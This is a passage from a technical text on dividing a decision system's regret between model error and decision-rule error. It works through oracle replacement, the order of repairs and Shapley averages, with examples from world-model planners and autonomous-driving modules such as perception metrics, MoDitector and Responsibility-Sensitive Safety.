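Adding A and W cancels the score with the true model, so R = A + W. Only the model may change between the two runs. If the rule also gets a larger computing budget, a better search method or more information, the difference in scores will include the effect of that change too.

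The three faulty cars from the braking example illustrate the division. The true forecast for the object was 10%. The figures are expected costs, so R here is each car's expected cost as built minus the lowest achievable expected cost.

| Car | Cost as built | Cost with the true forecast | Lowest cost | R | A | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong threshold | 10 | 10 | 0.9 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 0 |
| Wrong forecast | 10 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 9.1 | 0 | 9.1 |
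| Two faults that cancel | 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0 | 9.1 | −9.1 |

For the first two cars, the experiment assigns the regret to the part that needs repair. The third car's two faults cancel, so it has no regret, but it has a large A and an equally large negative W. W is negative whenever a faulty model helps a faulty rule. R and A can't be negative, because no policy scores higher than the best one.

Gao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *IMWM*, ran this kind of experiment on two simulated tasks. In Two-Room an agent must go through a doorway to a goal in the next room, and in OGBench-Cube it must push a block to a target. The planner draws 300 candidate action sequences, keeps the 30 whose predicted result is closest to an image of the goal, draws new candidates around those, and repeats the process 30 times. The researchers replaced the learned predictions with the simulator's own dynamics and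 did not change the search or the measure of closeness. Their success rates, from 600 episodes per task, are enough to calculate A and W if their best planner serves as the reference.

| Task | As built | True dynamics | Best planner | R | A | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | 87.7% | 85.5% | 99.2% | 11.5 | 13.7 | −2.2 |
| OGBench-Cube | 66.2% | 76.8% | 94.7% | 28.5 | 17.9 | 10.6 |

The negative W in Two-Room may be due to chance. If the runs are independent, its 95% interval is about −2.2 ± 3.9 points, compared with 10.6 ± 5.1 for OGBench-Cube. The large values of A are better established, and the search logs show their cause. In 86 of the 87 failed Two-Room episodes with true dynamics, and in 127 of the 139 failed OGBench-Cube episodes, none of the candidates at either logged planning point reached the goal. Even with perfect forecasts, a planner can't choose an action that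 isn't among its candidates. Yang and colleagues make the same point about MuZero, whose results depend on both its predictions and the moves its search explores.

### Why records of failures are not enough

The second run can require a lot of resources, so it would be convenient to calculate A and W from records of the system in normal use. Zhu and colleagues prove that this can be impossible, using an example that can be pictured as three doors and a prize of 10. The left door never leads to the prize, the right door always does, and the middle door does with a probability that differs from world to world.

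The system's learned model predicts that no door leads to the prize. Its decision rule compares only the left and middle doors, opens the one with the higher predicted score, and opens the left door if the scores are equal. So the system always opens the left door and gets nothing. The best policy opens the right door and gets 10, so the regret is 10 in every world.

With a true model, the same rule would open the middle door. Let λ be the amount by which that door's expected prize falls short of 10, so that the chance of finding the prize there is 1 − λ/10. The division then depends on λ:

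| | λ = 3 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the prize behind the middle door | 70% | 20% |
| Score as built | 0 | 0 |
| Score with the true model | 7 | 2 |
| Best score | 10 | 10 |
| A | 3 | 8 |
| W | 7 | 2 |

In both worlds, the record shows that the system opened the left door and found no prize in every episode. Comparing the forecasts with the record doesn't help either, because the model correctly predicted that the left door would have no prize and is wrong only about doors the system never opens.

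The theorem extends this to every λ from 0 to 10. Suppose a method produces an estimate x of A from the records. The records are the same whether A is 0 or 10, so the method gives the same estimates in both worlds. The errors in the two worlds are |x| and |10 − x|, which sum to at least 10, so the average error is 5 or more in at least one world. Always guessing 5 does as well in the worst case as any other method. No method can decide whether all the regret belongs to the model or all of it to the rule more reliably than a coin toss. More episodes don't help, and neither does access to the learned model and the exact decision rule.

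The same is true when the rule estimates each door's value from a limited number of imagined attempts, even if the evaluator can read all of them. Suppose the rule imagines N attempts per door with the true model, and the middle door succeeds with probability p. The rule chooses that door only if at least one imagined attempt succeeds, so the expected score is 10p(1 − (1 − p)ᴺ). For p = 0.7, increasing N from 1 to 3 raises this score, and therefore W, from 4.9 to about 6.8, and lowers A from 5.1 to about 3.2. Only the rule's budget of imagined attempts has changed, so a reported division should state that budget.

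The theorem describes a worst case, and many records contain more information than the one it assumes. In the braking example, a log of forecasts and outcomes was enough to identify the faulty model, because a pedestrian is there whether the car brakes or not. Ordinary records lack the results of actions the system never took, but a system that sometimes tries other actions, even at random, will record some of those results.

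### Recovering the division by intervention

An evaluator who can open the middle door can get information missing from the records. One attempt isn't enough, because the prize may or may not appear whether its probability is 20% or 70%. But if the evaluator opens the door ten times and concludes that λ = 3 when the prize appears at least five times, the chance of a wrong conclusion is below 5%, whichever probability is correct. The evaluator can then calculate what the rule would have done with a true model. Alternatively, the evaluator can run the rule with the true model and measure its score directly.

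Zhu and colleagues tested the first approach in simulated worlds with 16 states and four actions. They built 400 paired cases. Within each pair, the learned model and the record were the same, and only the result of one untried action differed. The attribution was correct 50.25% of the time from the records alone and 100% of the time with the largest number of targeted trials. The trials also reduced the error in the estimated model effect from 0.090 to 0.019. This confirms that the missing information was about the untried action, but the experiment was designed in a way that made that information easy to find. A real system may have thousands of untried actions, and the evaluator often won't know which ones matter.

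For the direct approach, the paper gives a formula for how accurate the estimates will be. The evaluator runs m new episodes with each of three policies: the system as built, the same rule with the true model, and a reference policy whose average score is within ω of the best possible. The estimate of A is the reference score minus the score with the true model, and the estimate of W is the score with the true model minus the score as built. Let D be the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores in an episode, and let

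t = D√(ln(6/δ) / (2m)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate of W is within 2t of its true value, and the estimate of A is within 2t + ω.

Suppose a planning agent succeeds in 60% of episodes as built and 80% with a true model, and the reference policy succeeds in 98%, with 1,000 episodes for each. The estimates are W = 20 points and A = 18 points. Each episode scores 0 or 1, so D = 1, and for 95% confidence δ = 0.05. Then t = √(ln 120 / 2,000) ≈ 0.049, and the margin is about 9.8 points on each estimate, with ω added for A. The experiment shows that both parts contribute to the loss, but not which contributes more. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 10,600 episodes for each policy.

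This margin is cautious because it holds however the scores vary. For simple success rates, the usual normal approximation gives W = 20 ± 3.9 points from the same 1,000 episodes. Running all three policies on the same starting situations can reduce the uncertainty, and the formula remains valid. All three policies have to be final before the episodes begin, because a reference policy chosen for its good results on those episodes would make A look too large.

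### The order of replacement

Zhu and colleagues replace the model first and assign the remaining loss to the rule. An evaluator could instead improve the rule first, and the result may be very different. In the three-door example, a better rule would compare all three doors, but it would gain nothing with the learned model, because the model predicts that every door fails and the rule would still open the left one. In this order, the rule's share is 0 and the model's share is 10, whatever the value of λ.

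The planning agent needs one more result to show the same effect. Suppose that a better rule with the learned model succeeds in 65% of episodes, and that the reference policy at 98% is the better rule with the true model. The four invented results are then:

| | Present rule | Better rule |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model | 60% | 65% |
| True model | 80% | 98% |

Replacing both the model and the decision rule gains 38 points, but each part's share depends on which one the evaluator replaces first. Replacing the model first gains 20 points, and then replacing the rule gains another 18. Replacing the rule first gains 5 points, and then replacing the model gains another 33.

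The two orders differ by the interaction, 98 − 80 − 65 + 60 = 13 points. These points appear only when a better rule is combined with accurate forecasts, and each order assigns them to whichever part is repaired second. The quantity A therefore includes the whole interaction. A team that read A = 18 as the benefit of improving the rule would gain only 5 points while the learned model was still in place.

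*Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* uses the opposite order, which doesn't require a true model. It keeps the learned model, replaces the planner, and counts every failure that the new planner avoids as a search error. The learned models process actions in blocks of five. The released planner draws the five actions independently, so they tend to cancel out, while the new planner draws one action and repeats it five times. Over 1,188 episodes, the new planner reduced failures from 135 to 61. At least 55% of the original failures were therefore search errors, or at least 38% after allowing for sampling error.

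This is a lower bound because a better planner might avoid some of the other 61 failures. No one can try every planner, so the true share of model error is unknown, but it can't be more than those 61 failures. The bound is valid only if the new planner has no extra knowledge or computing budget, because either could help it avoid failures that count as model errors.

The same study includes a two-by-two comparison of two learned models, DINO-WM and DDP-WM, each tested in 450 episodes with both planners:

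| Failures | Released planner | New planner |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 28 | 10 |
| DDP-WM | 36 | 18 |

The new planner removes 18 failures with either model, and the models differ by 8 failures with either planner. The interaction is zero, so the order of replacement does not affect the totals, though it has a small effect within individual tasks. On the Wall navigation task, DDP-WM has two fewer failures than DINO-WM with the released planner, but they have the same number with the new one.

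Interactions can also be negative, when two repairs fix many of the same failures. On OGBench-Cube, Gao and colleagues report that true dynamics raise the original planner's success rate by 10.6 points. They give no result for their best planner with true dynamics, but it already succeeds 94.7% of the time without them, so they could add at most 5.3 points. These figures put the interaction at −5.3 points or lower. Adding the gains from the two separate repairs would give an impossible success rate of 105.3%.

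### What an average of the two orders means

One way to avoid choosing an order is to average the shares from both orders. In the invented table, the model's average share is (20 + 33)/2 = 26.5 points and the rule's is (5 + 18)/2 = 11.5, which add up to the full 38 points. With two parts, averaging gives each part half of the interaction. This average is an example of the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members, and which extends to any number of parts.

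The average is a convention for sharing credit and doesn't predict the gain from any repair; none in the table gains 26.5 points. If the team can make only one repair, the relevant figures are the first gains, 20 points for the model and 5 for the rule. If it has already decided to make both, it will gain 38 points however the credit is divided.

An average can also hide the danger of making repairs in the wrong order. Consider again the car whose two faults cancel. If engineers correct the forecast first, the expected loss rises by 9.1, then falls by 9.1 when they correct the threshold. If they correct the threshold first, the car brakes for this object throughout and the expected loss never changes. Averaged over the two orders, correcting the forecast raises the expected loss by 4.55 and correcting the threshold lowers it by 4.55. The engineers would learn more from the four separate results,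 which show that they should correct the threshold first or release both corrections together.

Larger systems have more combinations to test. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components in a language-model agent: tool use, reasoning, reflection, memory and planning. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several facts, adding tool use raised accuracy by 17.7 points on average. Adding planning lowered it by 2.9 points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.5. These values measure the effect of including a component, not the effect of correcting a faulty one.

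The same study's results on mathematics problems show that a component's average contribution may reveal little about its effect in a particular agent. Memory contributes 1.5 points on average. Adding it to tool use and reflection raises accuracy from 33% to 38%, but adding it to tool use, reasoning and reflection lowers accuracy from 43% to 42%. With 100 questions per combination, both differences could be due to chance. Accuracy is only 24% when all five components are present, which is clearer evidence that they interfere with one another.

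*Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) is more optimistic. It replaces an agent's default modules with test versions in every combination, and reports that modules with high Shapley values produce predictable gains when combined. One would expect this where interactions between modules are small, so an evaluator should check the interactions before relying on the average. With two parts, this takes only four runs, and reporting all four results seems better than reporting the average alone.

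An average also doesn't show what caused a particular failure. A model share of 26.5 out of 38 points doesn't mean that the model caused 70% of the failures, because some episodes fail only when both parts are faulty and others fail if either is. Li, Lee and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for errors at different moments in a run in *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap*. They point out that a model can get many visual details wrong without harm and then cause a catastrophe by missing one critical event. Methods that average over simulated runs attribute failure to the errors that usually cause harm, which may not be the ones that mattered in the run under investigation.

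Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, classify individual failures by taking a plan known to work and scoring it with the planner's own measure, which uses the learned model's predictions. If the plan scores better than every candidate the planner tried, they label the failure a search failure, because the planner would have chosen that plan if the search had found it. Otherwise they label it a scoring failure. Search failures made up 52 of 62 failures on PushT, a task of pushing a T-shaped block into position, and none of the 152 failures on Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks.

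The Metaworld result came from faulty predictions. When the researchers applied the same measure to the outcomes the simulator produced, it distinguished successes from failures well, with an AUROC of 0.94 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Its AUROC was 0.54 on the predicted outcomes. A better model would therefore probably help on Metaworld, while a larger search would probably help on PushT.

On PushT, *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* attributes at least 34% of failures to search, while Jia and colleagues found 84%. The two figures are compatible because 34% is a lower bound, and a known solution can reveal that the search missed a good plan even if the new planner also misses it.

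Jia and colleagues acknowledge limits to these labels. A search failure doesn't guarantee that more search would succeed, and a scoring failure doesn't rule out that the search also missed a good plan. The labels also depend on the combination of model and planner. When the researchers stored the PushT models at lower numerical precision without changing the planner, the failures became mostly scoring failures.

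### Conditions for a valid replacement

Dividing the loss requires a true model, usually a simulator that can return to the current state and try each candidate action. Gao and colleagues attempted this on a third task, Push-T, but had to exclude it. Information about contacts between objects persisted when the simulator returned to an earlier state, so the supposedly true predictions were wrong. They fixed this, but another workaround, meant to keep contacts stable, changed the physics and reduced the original system's success rate from 94% to 30%. Testing the unchanged system in the modified simulator revealed the problem. Evaluators should run this test before replacing the model or the rule, because if the score changes while both are the same, the experiment has altered something else.

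Outside simulators, a true model may exist for only part of the task. An expert can determine whether the rules permit a refund, but no one has a true model of how each customer would react to a refusal. Replacing only the judgement about the rules with the expert's would measure the effect of errors in that judgement, but errors in predicting the customer's reaction would remain in A.

A true model must also use the same information as the learned one. Where a system can't observe everything, Zhu and colleagues define the true model as the correct probability of each next observation, given what the system has observed and done so far. In the braking example this is the 10% forecast. Suppose the evaluator instead tells the car with the 50% threshold whether each object really is a pedestrian. As with a better camera, the threshold then does no harm, and the expected cost falls to zero. The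 calculation gives W = 10 and A = −0.9, which attributes the loss to the correct forecast and none of it to the badly wrong threshold. The negative A is a warning sign because it means that, with that information, the system scored better than the supposed best policy.

The rule has to be able to use the replacement too. This is straightforward when the two parts exchange something simple, such as a probability or, in many driving systems, the positions of other road users. It is harder with a language model, which may ignore or misread an accurate forecast. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) examined cases in which access to a world model improved an agent's performance and cases in which it made performance worse. If a true model brings no improvement, the evaluator should read the agent's records to see whether it used the forecasts. The remaining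 loss still belongs to A by definition, but the remedy may be to present the forecast more clearly rather than to replace the decision rule.

Even a rule that interprets the forecast correctly may respond to it erratically. Zhu and colleagues give an example with three actions, which here have true rewards of 0, 0 and 10. The learned model's only error is to predict 0.01 for the first action. The rule selects the second action whenever the first has a positive predicted reward, and otherwise selects the third. The system therefore gets 0 with the learned model but would get 10 with the true one. All of the regret is in W, although the forecast is wrong by only 0.01 and most engineers would repair the rule. A large W isn't proof of a poor model, because W measures how much the model's errors reduce the reward under a particular rule.

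A depends on the reference policy. If the best possible success rate for the planning agent is 100% instead of 98%, then A is 20 points instead of 18. An evaluator who uses the best policy found so far should report A as a minimum, apart from sampling error. For a fair comparison, the reference policy should also see only the observations that the tested agent sees. The best planner in Gao and colleagues' study starts its search from stored demonstrations and uses a second model trained on them, neither of which the original planner had. Some of the 17.9 points of A on OGBench-Cube may therefore reflect knowledge the original planner lacked rather than poor use of the knowledge it had. W doesn't depend on the reference policy, so an evaluator without a credible reference policy can still report W.

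## Replacing parts with ground truth in driving systems

A driving simulator holds the true position of every object, so an evaluator can use oracle replacement on a single crash as well as on average scores. In a modular car, the procedure has five steps:

1. Run the car in the simulator until it crashes, recording every module's output and the true state of the scene.
2. Rerun the same scenario unchanged, to check that the crash happens again.
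3. Replace one module's output with a correct one, starting shortly before the crash.
4. Let the other modules respond to the corrected output, and see whether the crash still happens.
5. Restore that module and repeat the test with the next one.

The unchanged rerun is necessary because some simulators give slightly different results each time, and a crash that disappears by chance would look like a successful repair.

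For perception, the correct output is the simulator's list of objects. For prediction, the evaluator can use the paths that the other vehicles took in the recorded run, though those paths stop being correct if the vehicles react to the car's new behaviour. Planning and control have no single correct output, since many paths through a junction are safe, so the evaluator has to choose one, and that choice can determine the result.

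### Repair rates in MoDitector

*MoDitector* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of test to Pylot, an open-source driving system with separate modules, in the CARLA simulator. It varies the weather and other vehicles' movements in four situations: joining a highway, leaving one, and turning left or right at a junction without signals. It searches for collisions in which exactly one module made an error in the last half-second before the collision.

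An error in one module can cause errors in later ones, so the program evaluates most modules against the input they received. It compares perception's output with the true objects, but compares each predicted path with the true path shifted by perception's error in the vehicle's position. It counts a plan as wrong if the planned path hits an object at the position the earlier modules forecast, even if that forecast was wrong. It counts control as wrong if the car's motion departs from the plan.

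The researchers then reran each collision with the suspect module's output replaced. The numbers of collisions are averages over three searches.

| Module | Collisions | Replacement | Collisions prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 55.3 | true positions and sizes of objects | 89.2% |
| Prediction | 75.3 | paths the other vehicles took in the recorded run | 89.3% |
| Planning | 71.7 | immediate braking | 100% |
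| Control | 14.3 | immediate braking | 100% |

The figures for perception and prediction are good evidence that the program usually identifies an error that mattered. In roughly a tenth of cases the car crashed even with correct information because, as Wang and colleagues explain, the later modules may not act safely on it.

The two figures of 100% are much weaker evidence. Immediate braking prevents many collisions whatever their cause, so its success here does not show that the planner or the controller was at fault. Applying the same braking to the collisions attributed to perception would test this. If it prevented nearly all of those too, the 100% figures would not help identify which module had failed.

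The half-second window also limits the diagnosis. Suppose perception misses a vehicle two seconds before a crash and detects it only one second before, when no safe path remains. The program would ignore the early error and might attribute the crash to the planner because its path was unsafe.

Two existing search programs found 363 collisions in Pylot, and 237 of them (65%) didn't fit the one-module definition, typically because several modules had made errors. The repair rates don't cover these cases, which are probably the hardest to diagnose.

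### Why a repaired run does not prove a sole cause

Suppose a planner passes parked cars with a clearance of 0.5 metres, and perception places one of them 0.6 metres too far to the side, so the car scrapes it. Correcting the position would prevent the scrape, but so would having the planner leave a full metre. An evaluator who tried only one of these repairs would blame only the component it changed, even though the scrape resulted from the position error and the narrow clearance together.

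Engineers can't remove every position error, so widening the margin may be the better repair even though the perception error is more obvious. In other crashes, either fault alone would have been enough. Neither repair then prevents the crash by itself, and an evaluator who replaced one module at a time might wrongly clear both. Evaluators can distinguish these cases by testing the two replacements both separately and together, because the effect of one replacement can depend on whether the other has been made, which is also why the order of replacement affected the division of a loss.

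The replacement planner should also be a fair reference policy, meaning it receives the same faulty list of objects as the original. In the example, a planner that allowed for the detector's usual errors would leave a metre of clearance and avoid the scrape, so the original planner shares the fault. If perception had missed the parked car completely, a competent planner with the same information would have had no reason to avoid it. Immediate braking would still have prevented that crash, but only because the evaluator knew when to brake.

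### Weighing perception errors by their effect on the plan

Perception errors are common, and most are harmless. Wang and colleagues added random errors to one module at a time in 100 runs that had been free of failures. Errors of up to 10% in the detected boxes caused failures in 3% of runs, and errors of up to 50% caused failures in 19%. Errors of up to 0.1 metres in the predicted paths caused failures in 1% of runs, and errors of up to 1 metre caused failures in 45%. A detector's accuracy is a poor guide to how safely the car will drive, because missing a distant parked car can lower the accuracy score as much as missing one that is braking just ahead.

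In *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) proposed an early alternative. They trained a neural planner to predict where a human driver would go, then ran it once on the true objects and once on the detected objects. For each moment in the next few seconds, the planner produces a probability for every position the car might occupy. The metric sums the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, between the two sets of probabilities over those moments. It is zero when perception is perfect.

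Suppose a planner has only two options, and it gives braking a probability of 90% with the true objects and 10% with the detected ones. The divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.9), or about 1.76. If a different detection error only lowers the probability from 90% to 89%, the divergence is about 0.0005. The metric therefore gives much more weight to the error that changes what the car is likely to do, and nobody has to specify in advance which objects matter.

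In scenes where this metric disagreed with the standard ones, people agreed with this metric 79% of the time. The metric assumes that other road users don't react to the car over those few seconds, so it measures the quality of the immediate plan and leaves out how the encounter would develop.

A change of plan is also an imperfect measure of harm. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (Li and Yang, 2023) gives the example of a car that makes a large, inconvenient but harmless detour around a traffic cone that doesn't exist, while another car swerves only slightly and hits a real cone. In a further example, perception reports two nonexistent cones, one on each side of the car's path. The planner assigns the path a higher cost because it passes close to them, but the plan doesn't change, so a metric based on the plan alone would miss the error.

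Their metric instead measures the change in the planner's preferences. It starts from the action that is best given the true situation and calculates how much perception errors reduce that action's advantage over each alternative. The largest reduction is the score. In the earlier braking example, which has only one alternative to braking, the advantage of braking is 101p − 1, where p is the probability of a pedestrian. The true probability is 10%.

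| Forecast | Advantage of braking | Action | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.10 | brakes | 0 |
| 2% | 1.02 | brakes | 8.08 |
| 0.1% | −0.90 | drives on | 10.00 |

The car still brakes at a forecast of 2%, so this error doesn't affect the outcome. The metric nevertheless gives it most of the penalty it gives the error that makes the car drive on. This makes the metric useful for finding errors that almost changed a decision, but it would be misleading as an estimate of how often the car fails.

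Li and Yang also show that the worst error depends on the planner. They tested a car travelling at 14 metres per second whose planner limits braking for comfort, so it needs about 30 metres to stop. If perception misses a stationary obstacle 20 metres ahead, the error makes little difference because the car would have hit it anyway. Missing one at 30 metres is worse because the car could have stopped just in time. The 2020 metric and a distance-based one both gave the miss at 20 metres the worse score. A car that brakes harder can stop in about 20 metres, so for that car the miss at 20 metres does matter.

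Ten drivers compared pairs of scenes with real detector errors and agreed with the expected-utility metric over the 2020 metric 61% of the time. As the researchers trained a detector for 15 passes through its data, its conventional score tended to keep rising, but neither planner-based metric improved much after the seventh pass, so the later training was improving the detector in ways that hardly affected driving.

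All such scores are valid only for the planner that produced them. If a planner ignores cyclists, failing to detect a cyclist doesn't change its plan, so the metric rates the error as harmless. Li and Yang therefore advise verifying the planner first and comparing scores only if they come from the same planner.

Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024) argue in *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline* that a module's estimate of its own uncertainty is meaningful only in relation to the part of the system that uses it. If a car brakes only when a forecast probability exceeds 50%, improving the forecast from 10% to 30% doesn't change what the car does. They propose measuring the whole system's robustness as the range of input errors over which its average loss stays below a chosen limit.

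### Testing a planner with realistic errors

Developers often test planners with the true positions of all objects, so the tests don't show how the planners react to an imperfect detector. Adding random noise to these positions only partly solves the problem, because real detectors make structured errors. For example, a camera-based detector may report the same vehicle twice at different distances or misjudge the direction of a whole row of parked cars.

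In *EMPERROR*, Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2025) trained a generative model to imitate the errors of three camera-based detectors. Given the true scene, the model produces a list of objects that a detector might have reported. The researchers then searched the plausible lists for ones that made a planner choose a path leading to a collision.

When the planner received the most likely imitated errors for one detector, 3.36% of its paths led to a collision, close to the 3.20% with the real detector's output. The worst plausible errors raised the collision rate from 3.36% to 6.20%, an increase of 85%. For the other two detectors, the increases were 65% and 75%. These harmful errors were no larger overall than a real detector's errors on the same recordings, but some caused the planner to accelerate or brake suddenly in stationary traffic.

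These figures show that the planner is fragile, but they aren't crash rates. The search selected for harmful errors, and the test was open-loop, comparing a three-second plan with recorded traffic. A car that replans several times a second might correct some of these plans before a collision, or it might repeat the error.

### Systems trained end to end

A system trained end to end may have no list of objects that an evaluator can replace with ground truth. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) instead looked for predictions inside the network in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*. They studied policies trained to imitate human drivers, policies trained by trial and error in simulation, and a model that predicts the paths of several vehicles. These networks receive the positions of other vehicles directly, so the study covers prediction and planning but not camera perception.

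Linear probes are simple classifiers that read a particular fact from a network's internal activity. One probe estimated which square of an eight-by-eight grid another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later, and another estimated the car's own planned position. Before collisions, the imitation policy's internal signal for nearby vehicles was weak and diffuse until the last second, when it became concentrated close to the car, too late to avoid the crash. The policy trained by trial and error showed a similar pattern, but it crashed too rarely to provide much evidence.

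To test whether the predictions affected the plan, the researchers altered them. They took the direction in the network's activity that corresponds to a particular future position, added it to the network's representation of another vehicle, and read the car's plan again. Correcting a wrong prediction improved the plan in 8 of 16 cases for the imitation policy, 5 of 5 for the trial-and-error policy and 7 of 13 for the path-prediction model. In a separate test, they moved another vehicle's predicted path into conflict with the car's, or otherwise changed the prediction so that the car should replan. The plan adapted as expected in 93 of 147 cases across the three systems.

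This is the closest equivalent to oracle replacement for such a system, and it suggests that wrong predictions cause some of the bad plans. It is less conclusive than replacing a module's output because the researchers read the new plan from the network rather than letting the car drive it, and because the samples are small. When a correction fails to improve the plan, the cause may be the planning, or the change may not have corrected the prediction as intended.

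Another way to examine planning is to leave perception out. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) trained a planner that receives a simple map and the true positions of objects in CARLA, so detection errors can't explain its failures. An evaluator can also move a vehicle or delete a traffic cone in the input and see how the plan changes, which is much harder with camera images. The planner completed 83.8% of the routes in Bench2Drive, a set of short driving tests, compared with 92.3% for the rule-based driver it had learned from.

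Editing the scenes exposed several faults in planning:

- When the researchers moved roadworks to the opposite lane, the planner still swerved as if they were in its own.
- When they removed the cones behind a roadworks sign, it drove towards the sign.
- When they turned the car by about 10 to 15 degrees, as if it had already begun to overtake, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed despite oncoming traffic.

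Gerstenecker and colleagues attribute these faults mainly to the training data. The rule-based driver begins to overtake only when the road is clear, so the planner apparently learned to treat the car's angle as a sign that it is. More varied demonstrations might correct this, but a better detector would not.

The planner's input gave the correct position of every object it listed but omitted roadside fences, so the planner repeatedly hit them. This is a failure of the predictive model, because its representation of the road was incomplete. The experiments ran entirely in simulation, and some of the faults may be specific to CARLA's limited range of obstacles.

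### When open-loop scores mislead

A planner can score higher on open-loop tests yet drive worse. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) adapted a publicly released planner to a new vehicle and city. They scored its plans on recordings, then tested it in 90 four-second events in a simulator that generated new camera images as the car moved.

| Version | Open-loop score | Closed-loop success | Collisions |
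|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.698 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| After imitating local drivers | 0.784 | 84.4% | 7.8% |
| Then rewarded for the complete planned path | 0.809 | 78.1% | 12.2% |
| Instead rewarded for the motion carried out | 0.785 | 95.2% | 1.9% |

The version with the best open-loop score had the lowest success rate and the most collisions. Success fell from 82.2% to 78.1%, a difference of only about four events out of 90, which could be due to chance. The researchers' explanation for the drop is more persuasive because they tested the mechanism directly.

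The car plans several seconds ahead but carries out only the first 0.53 seconds before planning again. In the version with the best open-loop score, the first part of the plan was on average 0.70 metres per second faster than the car's current speed when the camera images were held fixed, compared with 0.18 in the released version. Each new plan starts from the higher speed and adds to it, so seven plans in a row could add nearly 5 metres per second if nothing counteracted the error. This error barely affects the open-loop score, which changed by less than 0.001 on average when the researchers made the first part of recorded human paths 1 metre per second faster.

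They then repaired the decision rule without generating any new images. During training, they let the car's speed and position follow its own plans while the camera images stayed as recorded. They rewarded the resulting motion, with an added incentive to keep changes of speed close to those of human drivers. The success rate rose to 95.2%. When they also generated new images during training, the success rate was 93.0% and each simulated run took about 19 times as long. The fault therefore seems to have been in how the planner responded to its own speed, and to have had little to do with the camera images.

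Open-loop and closed-loop results sometimes improve together. On NAVSIM, a public set of driving tests, the same reward for the complete path raised the open-loop score from 0.862 to 0.880 and closed-loop success from 88.3% to 89.6%. An open-loop score is most likely to mislead when it is insensitive to changes in the part of the plan the car carries out. An evaluator can check for this by slightly altering that part of a recorded path and seeing whether the score changes.

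### Formal rules for decisions

Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed a stricter separation in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Their framework, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, requires decisions to follow formal rules and uses statistics only to validate sensing. Under these rules, a car must keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, not cut in recklessly, give way even to a driver who wrongly takes priority, and be careful where its view is blocked. The car must also avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another.

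Each rule has a mathematical form. For following distance, suppose the rear car travels at speed v and the front car at speed w. In the worst case, the front car brakes at its maximum rate B. The rear car accelerates at rate a for a response time ρ, then brakes at a rate of at least b. The minimum safe distance is

d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B),

or zero if the result is negative. If both cars travel at 15 metres per second, with ρ = 1 second, a = 3, b = 5 and B = 8 metres per second squared, d is about 35 metres.

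This lets engineers classify an error. If the car measures a gap of 40 metres when the true gap is 30, its decision to continue follows the rule and the error is in sensing. If it correctly measures 30 metres and continues anyway, the error is in the decision. Engineers can use a proof to check whether the planner follows the rule, so they don't need to drive billions of miles to estimate how often it breaks the rule.

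The proof depends on its physical assumptions. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) shows that slopes, road surfaces and the condition of the brakes complicate the formula, especially when they change during braking. If the rear car is on ice and can brake at only 2 metres per second squared while the front car has reached dry road, the safe distance in the example rises from 35 to about 83 metres. A car that never allowed for such conditions would sometimes be unsafe, but always allowing for them would be impractical in traffic. The formula's proposers say that society and regulators should agree on which assumptions are reasonable. The IEEE 2846 standard (2022) lists the kinds of assumption that such models need but does not set their values.

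Another objection is that a car can follow every rule and still be in a crash. The proposers accept this and argue that the realistic aim is never to cause a crash, since no car can guarantee that it will never be in one. For example, a car with vehicles on all sides can't escape if a neighbour swerves into it. Never causing a crash is a reasonable standard for judging decisions, but an evaluator still has to count all crashes, because passengers can be hurt whoever is to blame.

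### Independent failures and shared causes

Sensing still needs a statistical test, and the proposed target is about one fatal error per billion hours. Testing for that rate directly is impractical, so the proposal is to combine several sensing systems and test each one separately. This depends on the systems failing independently.

Suppose a camera system misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000 and a lidar system, which measures distance with lasers, misses 1 in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both systems miss the same pedestrian with probability

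1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000.

By the rule of three, verifying the two rates separately takes about 30,000 and 3,000 encounters without a miss, while verifying the combined rate directly takes 30 million. Testing the rates separately and multiplying them seems to avoid almost all of the testing.

Now suppose that 1 encounter in 1,000 happens in dense fog, where the camera misses 5% of pedestrians and the lidar misses 50%. The camera's overall miss rate can still be 1 in 10,000 and the lidar's 1 in 1,000, because fog accounts for only half of each system's misses. If the two systems fail independently within fog, both miss the same pedestrian in 5% × 50% = 2.5% of foggy encounters. These joint misses alone occur in 1 in 40,000 of all encounters, which is 250 times the rate calculated by multiplying the overall miss rates. That calculation is wrong even if the systems fail independently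 within each type of weather, because fog makes both worse at once.

The proposal allows for some dependence, requiring only that any two systems fail together at most c times as often as they would if they were independent. A majority vote among three systems fails only if at least two of them fail, so if each fails with probability p, the vote fails with probability at most 3cp². If p is 1 in 100,000 per hour and c = 1, this limit is 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which meets the target. If c = 250, as in the fog example, the limit is 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, or 75 times the target.

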